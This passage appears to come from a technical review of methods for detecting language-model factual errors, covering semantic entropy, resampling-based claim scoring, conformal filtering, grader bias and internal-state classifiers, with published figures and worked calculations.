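Only Sim-Any directly helps someone who doesn't know which answers are correct. It can also fail where the others don't. Suppose six samples wrongly give Leeds as a birthplace, four correctly give Hull, and two answers count as similar only if they match. Each wrong answer matches five of the other nine, and each correct one matches only three, so Sim-Any is false. Sim-Correct still holds, because the correct answers all match each other and never match the wrong ones, and Sim-Separate ends in a tie.

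The researchers used eight datasets: three for question answering, two for news summarization and three for turning questions into database queries. They sampled 30 outputs for each prompt, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured similarity mainly by the share of words in common. All three versions held on average for all eight datasets. The difference was largest for Sim-Correct, unsurprisingly, since correct answers to a question with one right answer must resemble each other.

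The study's design may have strengthened the result. High temperatures tend to make outputs both less accurate and less alike, so mixing temperatures could link similarity to correctness even if the link were weak at any single temperature. Xiao and colleagues found stronger support for the hypothesis when they varied the temperature than when they kept it at 0.25. For question answering and summaries, they also judged correctness by word overlap with a reference text, which is close to how they measured similarity. This second problem does not affect the database queries, which counted as correct if they returned the right data.

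We also can't infer much about a particular question from an average over a dataset. The hypothesis holds when there are many ways to be wrong and the model doesn't favour any of them, but it fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Readers most need a warning on those questions.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues caution that their method doesn't guarantee factual accuracy, because it can't detect consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted these errors on trivia and science questions for nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many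 consistent errors or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

The exact share depends on the definition. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 raises it, because the samples agree more often. Requiring all 15 samples to match lowers it, because one unusual sample excludes an error that the model nearly always makes.

Semantic entropy was close to useless on consistent errors, with AUROCs from 0.36 to 0.54. Most of these are below 0.5, the score for guessing, because consistent errors have almost no spread by definition, while some correct answers vary. A program that treats low entropy as a sign of correctness will rank these errors above those correct answers.

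Common misconceptions can't explain all of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. If the errors came mainly from falsehoods that are widespread in training data, the two models should share more of them. A second model can therefore expose some errors that more samples from the first would only repeat. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly found that when one model's samples agreed, different models disagreed more about its wrong answers than about its right ones.

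Some confident errors occur on questions that the model can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in a new setting, either a child asking for help with a school project or two students taking a test. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. Of the resulting wrong answers, 10% to 40% were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

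These figures are shares of the errors on questions to which the model knew the answer, because the experiment left out all other questions. Chance alone doesn't explain them. With Llama and trivia questions, the confident errors identified by semantic entropy overlapped by 17% between the two settings, compared with under 3% for random selections of errors. *HACK* (2025) found that instruction-tuned and larger models also make confident errors on questions to which they know the answer.

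These errors are arbitrary, like the contradictions ChatGPT produced when its prompt changed. But a program that only repeats one prompt may get the same wrong answer every time.

### How later training changes spread

The training that turns a base model into an assistant can make its samples more alike. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples per question from versions of Qwen3 14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. All ten samples fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned model. Semantic entropy can't rank the answers to those questions.

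The effect varies greatly between models. The rate was 5.5% for an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, 1.0% for one based on Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3. The effect also depends on how the program groups answers. In Liu's main test of 790 questions, all the answers fell into one group for 40% of questions when the program compared pairs of adjacent words, and for 79% when it compared numerical representations of meaning. Some of this agreement is desirable, because a model that has learned the right answer should repeat it.

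Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In Liu's tests, 62% of questions had all their sampled answers in a single group at a temperature of 0.3, and 38% still did at 1.5. Earlier work reviewed in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also found that changing the temperature can't restore the variety that training removes.

Calibration seems to depend on the type of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one Mistral-based family. The base model and the version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair, was much more overconfident. Liu found a similar order in a Mistral-based family, where the rate of complete agreement among samples rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5%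 after imitation training and 4.0% after DPO. Complete agreement was still rare after DPO, so the share of samples giving an answer can stop matching its accuracy even when the samples still differ.

Results from Tomov and colleagues suggest that later training can also weaken the ranking of answers. On trivia questions, the score for semantic entropy fell between the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models, from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B. It rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.80 to 0.84.

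*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's outputs more alike in meaning, and that the effect can grow with model size. If resampled paragraphs vary less in which aspect of the topic they cover, resampling raises fewer false alarms, but if they vary less in the values they state, it misses real uncertainty. Measuring the overall variety of outputs doesn't separate these two effects.

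*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to the wording of a question than its base version. For instruction-tuned models, rewording the question may therefore reveal more uncertainty than drawing extra samples from one prompt.

### How much error is confabulation?

One reason to think that confabulations make up a large share of errors is that semantic entropy worked well in the 2024 experiments, which required many wrong answers to vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues add that semantic entropy did better than a classifier trained on the model's internal states, even though the classifier can in principle detect other kinds of error too. They conclude that confabulations are a principal category of error. The second argument is weaker, because the classifier may have been poor at detecting every kind of error.

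*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward a model for guessing when it is uncertain, much as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing. This is a reason to expect confabulation, since a model that guesses an obscure birth year could easily guess differently next time.

But guesses don't have to vary. Suppose a base model gives three years probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and later training sharpens these to 95%, 3% and 2% without adding any information about the architect. Nearly every sample now gives the same year. If that year is wrong, resampling would have caught the error before this training, but now the samples consistently repeat it. *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues more broadly that most uncertainty methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent rather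 than correct, and may therefore create a false sense of safety.

Published scores allow a rough estimate of the balance. If a share f of errors varies between samples and the rest are consistent, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = f × AUROC(varying errors) + (1 − f) × AUROC(consistent errors)

In tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy scored about 0.88 on average for varying errors and 0.46 for consistent ones. Given these values, the 2024 average of 0.79 implies that nearly 80% of errors varied, while the scores of 0.59 to 0.66 that Li and colleagues found for newer models imply that only about 30% to 50% did. These estimates could be far off, because the figures come from different models, questions and sampling settings, and because variation in correct answers can also lower a score. Still, they suggest that confabulation was the larger problem in 2024 models, and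 that the same can't be assumed of later ones.

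## How well the scores find errors in practice

Even if most errors vary between samples, a score can miss some of them and flag true claims by mistake. To measure how often each happens, researchers generate texts, check each claim against a reference, and see whether the false claims received the low scores.

### How a test is run

Bouchard and colleagues compared more methods on the same long texts than earlier studies had. They used 500 prompts for biographies and 400 on science and geography. For each prompt, five models each wrote one text to be checked and ten more samples, nearly 50,000 texts in total. The biographies averaged 80 to 96 words and the other texts 132 to 156.

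Gemini 2.5 Flash split each original text into claims and labeled each one as supported or unsupported by the subject's Wikipedia article. It also identified subjective claims, such as that a mountain is beautiful, which the researchers excluded because they can't be checked against an article. Between 65% and 79% of the remaining claims were true, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The scoring methods did not use these labels. The researchers then used the labels to calculate each method's AUROC.

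Mistakes in splitting the texts into claims probably had little effect. In the hand check of 410 claims described earlier, only one misstated the original text, and the splitter had missed three others.

### Results for claims and sentences

The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models, using each method's best variant for each model.

| Unit and method | Biographies | Science and geography |
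|---|---|---|
| Claims, support in whole samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claims, graph measures | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claims, questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentences, support in whole samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Sentences, best match in each sample | 0.62–0.70 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sentences, questions | 0.65–0.69 | 0.55–0.63 |

Graph measures had the highest AUROC in eight of the ten combinations of model and prompt type, but never beat simple support by more than 0.009. This lead may come from the choice of variants, since the researchers tried five graph measures and only three support formulas. Claim questions did poorly, probably because it is hard to ask about a very small claim without revealing the claim in the question.

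Simple support averaged 0.77 on biographies and 0.69 on the other texts. One possible reason is that the biographies covered both famous and obscure people, while the other prompts covered only subjects with long Wikipedia articles. If the researchers pooled the claims from all the texts, as is usual, nearly every comparison paired a true claim about one subject with a false claim about another. A score can do well on these comparisons just by separating familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which is less useful to someone reading a single biography.

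### Calibration and thresholds

The researchers measured calibration by grouping claims by score and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its share of true claims. Scores based on support in whole samples had an average gap of 10 to 15 percentage points on biographies and 14 to 17 on the other texts.

PageRank, one of the graph measures, ranked claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but was far worse calibrated. Its scores add up to 1 across all the claims and texts in the graph. Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies of one person contained about 66 distinct claims in 11 texts, so the average score was 1/77, or 0.013. Because 72% of the claims were true, the average gap between score and accuracy was 71 points. Rescaling the scores would fix the calibration but would require labelled claims.

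A user who wants to flag doubtful claims also needs a threshold. Bouchard and colleagues used Llama 4's texts to test whether a threshold chosen on one set of prompts works on the other. They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, apparently for the claims classified as true. On biographies, support scores reached an F1 of 0.840 with a threshold chosen on biographies and 0.812 with one chosen on the science and geography texts. They concluded that thresholds transfer well.

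This is weak evidence, because 69% of Llama 4's biographical claims were true. A program that called every claim true would have a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of about 0.81. On the science and geography texts, the same program would have an F1 of about 0.85, while the best thresholds reached at most 0.84. A user should therefore choose a threshold using labelled claims from their own subject, and check how many false claims it catches.

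### Scores for whole texts

The researchers also averaged the claim scores in each text and measured how well the average correlated with the text's share of true claims. On biographies, the correlation for support by entailment was 0.56 to 0.73. BERTScore, applied to whole texts, came fairly close at 0.54 to 0.67, while semantic entropy over whole texts reached only 0.31 to 0.47. Someone who only wants to know which biographies to distrust could therefore use BERTScore without splitting the texts into claims, but would not learn which parts to check.

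The average probability of the tokens in the original text had a correlation of about 0.5 for the two GPT models but only 0.03 for the two Gemini models. A measure that takes little compute may therefore work for one company's models but be useless for another's.

On the science and geography texts, the best correlation for each model was between 0.37 and 0.62. For three of the five models, the best method was to ask questions about each claim and check the answers for contradictions. The same method was close to guessing for single claims. Averaging over 25 or more claims cancels some of the random error in their scores, so a method that is too noisy to find a particular false claim can still give a rough idea of how accurate the text is.

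### What the methods cost

The next table shows how much extra work each method needs for a text with 25 claims in five sentences, based on the researchers' formulas. The calculations use ten new samples of the whole text and six answers to each question. A generation can be a new text, an answer to a question or a step such as splitting a text into claims.

| Method | Extra generations | Comparisons by the judge |
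|---|---|---|
| Claims, support in whole samples | 11 | 250 |
| Claims, graph measures | 31 | 750 |
| Claims, questions | 176 | 125 |
| Sentences, support in whole samples | 10 | 50 |
| Sentences, best match in each sample | 10 | 250 |
| Sentences, questions | 65 | 50 |

A new biography takes far more tokens to generate than a one-word answer, but each question also needs its own prompt. For one model and one set of prompts, the claim-support comparisons took about 2.5 hours on a single Nvidia T4 graphics processor, and the graph-measure comparisons took 7.5 hours. The researchers didn't try matching every claim with every claim in every sample, because that would have required about 6,250 comparisons per text.

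Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC of claim support by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model makes a claim, but that frequency only partly predicts whether the claim is true. Five samples would reduce the work for claim support to six extra generations and 125 comparisons, so five is a sensible default.

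### Dropping the doubtful claims

A program can also use the scores to edit a text. Jiang and colleagues deleted the low-scoring claims and had a language model rewrite the rest, which takes one more generation. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

In an average biography of 22 claims, this removes about five of the six errors, but also six of the 16 true claims. Someone compiling a list of facts may accept that loss, while a reader who wants a full account of a person's life may not.

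The edited biography also reads smoothly and gives no sign that anything is missing, though it no longer contains the claims that a careful reader might have questioned. Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may rely too much on such a text, which can still contain errors. Their software therefore returns the original text and the score of every claim along with the edited version. Marking doubtful claims instead of deleting them would avoid the problem more directly.

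### Filtering with a guarantee

Even when 90% of the claims are true, most texts may still contain an error. If errors were independent, a text with 11 claims would have no errors only 31% of the time. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a way to choose a threshold for removing claims so that, with a chosen probability such as 80%, no false claims remain in the text. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets thresholds from labelled examples and makes few assumptions about the model.

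Suppose people have labelled every claim in nine biographies. For each biography, the program finds the highest score that any false claim received, since removing every claim up to that score would leave only true ones. Sorted, these scores might be

0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80

A tenth biography also has a highest-scoring false claim. If it comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth score on the list, 0.60. If the program deletes every claim that scores 0.60 or less, the tenth biography will contain no false claims at least 80% of the time. In general, with n labelled texts and an allowed failure rate α, the threshold is the score in place

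k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.

The guarantee holds for any score, even a random one. A bad score gives high values to some false claims, which raises the threshold, so the program deletes nearly everything. Resampling therefore affects only how much text the program keeps.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three sets and labelled the claims themselves. Their best practical score counted how many of five new samples supported a claim and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. Filtering raised the share of error-free biographies from 25–30% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by roughly 15 percentage points, from around 75%.

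Filtering can leave little text. GPT-4 described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a political activist and historian from Bessarabia who belonged to the National Liberal Party and campaigned for union with Romania. The filtered version kept only his years of birth and death, his nationality, his activism and his origin. For a Colombian athlete, the filter removed every claim, and the program replaced the biography with advice to use a search engine. Such a reply counts as correct under the guarantee because it contains no false claim.

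The 80% is also an average over prompts. A system could be right about nearly all famous people and wrong about half of the obscure ones and still meet the target. The guarantee depends on accurate labels, and it can fail if users ask about subjects that differ from those in the labelled set. With a small labelled set, the threshold depends on which texts the set contains. When the researchers repeatedly split their 50 prompts into random halves, choosing the threshold on one and testing it on the other, the share of error-free texts typically varied by about 9 percentage points.

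Deleting a claim can also leave others without support. In one mathematics problem, the filter removed a wrong step and the final answer that followed from it, leaving a useful partial solution. But a filter that scores each step separately could also delete a step and keep one that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must be coherent as well as true.

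### When the grader is wrong

All of these results depend on a grader's labels. Bouchard and colleagues checked their labels by having GPT-4o regrade 400 claims and 400 sentences from each of four models. It agreed with the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences. Agreement was no higher or lower when Gemini was grading its own text, so its grading probably wasn't biased towards that text. However, two graders that use the same Wikipedia article can make the same mistake, for example by rejecting a true detail that the article leaves out.

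If the mistakes have nothing to do with the score, their effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of claims labelled true that are really false, and b the share labelled false that are really true. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (actual AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both at 10%, an actual AUROC of 0.83 would appear as 0.76. Random mistakes therefore lower the measured AUROC of every useful score, and they lower it most for the best scores. They don't change how the methods rank, so the comparison between methods would still be sound.

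Real graders' mistakes do change how the uncertainty scores rank. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (October 2026), Ilia and Aziz compared human labels with automatic ones on short answers to trivia and general-knowledge questions. They used four small Llama and Qwen models, seven uncertainty scores, and automatic judges ranging from exact word matching to GPT-5.4 mini.

For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, stated confidence was the best score, with an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels. With labels from even the better automatic judges, its AUROC fell by 0.11 on average, while that of semantic entropy, the fourth-best score, fell by only 0.03. For Qwen2.5 7B, plain entropy was the worst of the seven scores, with an AUROC of 0.67. With labels from the poorest judges, its AUROC rose by 0.29 on average, which ranked it close to first.

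Such reversals can happen when the judge and the uncertainty score share a bias. A judge based on word matching may reject long correct answers, and long answers also have lower probabilities. A score based on probability then seems to predict errors when it is predicting length. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work that found such length biases. They also found that judges with similar F1 scores could produce quite different rankings of the methods, so a judge whose verdicts usually match human ones may still rank the wrong method first.

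They recommend having people label a small sample and checking that the automatic judge ranks the scores in the same order as the human labels do. Of the 67 published papers on uncertainty that they surveyed, 61 used automatic judges, and only 14 of those did even the simpler check of comparing the judge's labels with human ones.

Their experiment didn't include long texts, but long texts carry a similar risk, since the grader may reject the same minor details that other samples leave out. Human labels for a few hundred claims from the same texts would show how much of the support scores' lead comes from this overlap.

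### When the comparison is wrong

Resampling methods also use a judge to decide whether samples agree, and its mistakes affect the score. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that this judge limits accuracy more than the formula that combines its decisions. They tested an entailment judge on pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence calling it the French capital. The judge gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. A general model for comparing sentences made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs that were identical except for one fact that made them contradict each other.

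The researchers trained a replacement for the entailment judge on answers by Llama 3.1 8B that another model had labelled as right or wrong. In training, two right answers to the same question counted as agreeing, and a right and a wrong answer counted as disagreeing. The new judge converts each answer, together with the question, into a list of numbers, so comparing answers takes only simple arithmetic. It processed 20 answers in 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, while the entailment judge took over a second.

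The new judge was put into several existing methods and tested on six other models, three of which answered questions about images. It helped in 120 of 126 comparisons. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and that of the best method overall rose from 0.68 to 0.76. With the new judge, the methods that compare several answers differed by less than 0.04, which supports the claim that the formula matters less than the judge.

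The improvement may be exaggerated because semantic entropy started unusually low. It scored only 0.58 on TriviaQA here, while Kuhn and colleagues had reached 0.83 on the same dataset with an entailment judge and a much older model. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing a problem specific to this set-up, such as answers of very uneven length.

These experiments also covered only answers to single questions, where every sample addresses the same fact. With long texts, the formula has to account for samples that don't mention a claim. In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the way it treated those samples changed the AUROC by about 0.06, so the formula still matters for long texts. They used only one entailment model, so their tests don't show how much a better one would help.

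### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking the model how likely a claim is to be true takes less computation than resampling, because it needs only one short prompt per claim and no new samples. Bouchard and colleagues showed each model the original prompt and one claim, and asked it to choose from six phrases, ranging from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)".

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies and 0.58 to 0.65 on the other texts. Support in whole samples did better for every model, by an average of about 0.13 on biographies and 0.07 on the other texts. Stated confidence had only six possible answers, which probably lowered its AUROC by producing many ties. Its average calibration gap ranged from 6 to 28 percentage points.

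Wang and Zhang point out that stated confidence may reflect a style of speaking the model learned in training and can change with the wording of the prompt. They compared 24 methods on question answering, all using only a model's outputs. None was best in every setting, but methods that combined several signals did well in most. Stated confidence and resampling can fail for different reasons, so using one to break ties in the other, as Mohri and Hashimoto did, is a way to benefit from both with little extra computation.

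Training can improve a model's stated confidence. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims with a confidence figure for each before writing the final text. An external checker labelled the claims, and another model corrected the figures that didn't match the labels. They then trained the model to prefer the corrected version, which kept the same claims. A later stage rewarded true claims but left the confidence figures out of the reward, because otherwise the model could learn to sound certain about everything.

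After the training, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67 on FactBench and from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact, two sets of open-ended factual prompts. On biographies, it fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.68, and the calibration gap grew from 12 to 19 points. The training did raise the share of true claims in the biographies from 46% to 66%, but the remaining errors were no easier to find, perhaps because it had removed the ones that were easiest to recognise.

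### Reading the model's internal states

Another approach trains a classifier on the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built classifiers that look for invented names, dates, citations and similar details. For each token, the simplest one takes a list of numbers h from a late layer of the model and calculates

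p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest p among its tokens. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of writing the text, and it can raise a warning before the sentence is finished. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model itself.

Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, labelled the entities for training and testing. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, together with the share of invented entities each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones.

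| Method | LongFact AUROC | Share caught | Medical prompts AUROC | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long texts | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Simple classifier | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Classifier with additions to the model | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

This is a large lead, but the labels may inflate it. In a check with errors planted in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If its mistakes were unrelated to the scores, the formula given earlier implies that even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82, whatever the share of invented entities. The classifiers scored higher, so either planted errors are harder to label than natural ones, or the classifiers learned to copy some of the labelling system's mistakes. For example, the system labels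 an entity as invented if a search finds too little information about it, so a classifier could score well by recognising obscure names. Semantic entropy was not trained on these labels, so it could not have learned to copy their mistakes.

Tests with known answers give a fairer comparison. On trivia questions, the simple classifier scored 0.95 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the scores were 0.86 and 0.79. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods scored almost the same on both sets of questions. The classifiers' advantage therefore seems real for the larger model, but smaller than the results on long texts suggest.

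Obeso and colleagues didn't test claim support, so the comparison also doesn't show that the classifiers beat it. Their AUROCs can't be compared with those of Bouchard and colleagues, who scored claims rather than entities. An entity can be real while the claim about it is false, as when a biography credits an architect with a library that someone else designed. Such errors are harder to catch with a detector that looks for invented details.

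Classifiers need access to a model's internal numbers, which companies usually don't provide. However, a classifier trained on one open model worked almost as well on text written by another, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A user could therefore check a closed model's text by running it through an open one. The result also suggests that the classifiers respond mostly to the content of the text, and less to the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. They could therefore help find errors that the model repeats in every sample, although the experiments didn't test this separately.

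Classifiers trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long texts than classifiers trained on long texts, and adding more short answers to the training data didn't close the gap.

### When errors are rare

Neither approach is reliable enough to act on automatically. Obeso and colleagues tested a program that stopped the model and declined to answer whenever the classifier's score passed a threshold. On a set of hard factual questions, thresholds that meaningfully reduced errors also blocked about half of the correct answers.

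False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a detector catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. In a text with 100 claims, 30 of them false, it flags on average 21 false claims and 7 true ones, so three out of four warnings are right. If only 5 of the 100 claims are false, the same detector, with the same AUROC, flags on average 3.5 false claims and 9.5 true ones, so nearly three out of four warnings are wrong.

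The published tests on long texts mostly come from the first situation. The five models that Bouchard and colleagues used date from 2024 and 2025, and the grader judged about 20% to 35% of their claims false. The studies from September and October 2026 used small open models that are at least as old. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes would need a much better detector for the warnings to be as trustworthy. Detection could also be harder if a larger share of the remaining mistakes are consistent errors.
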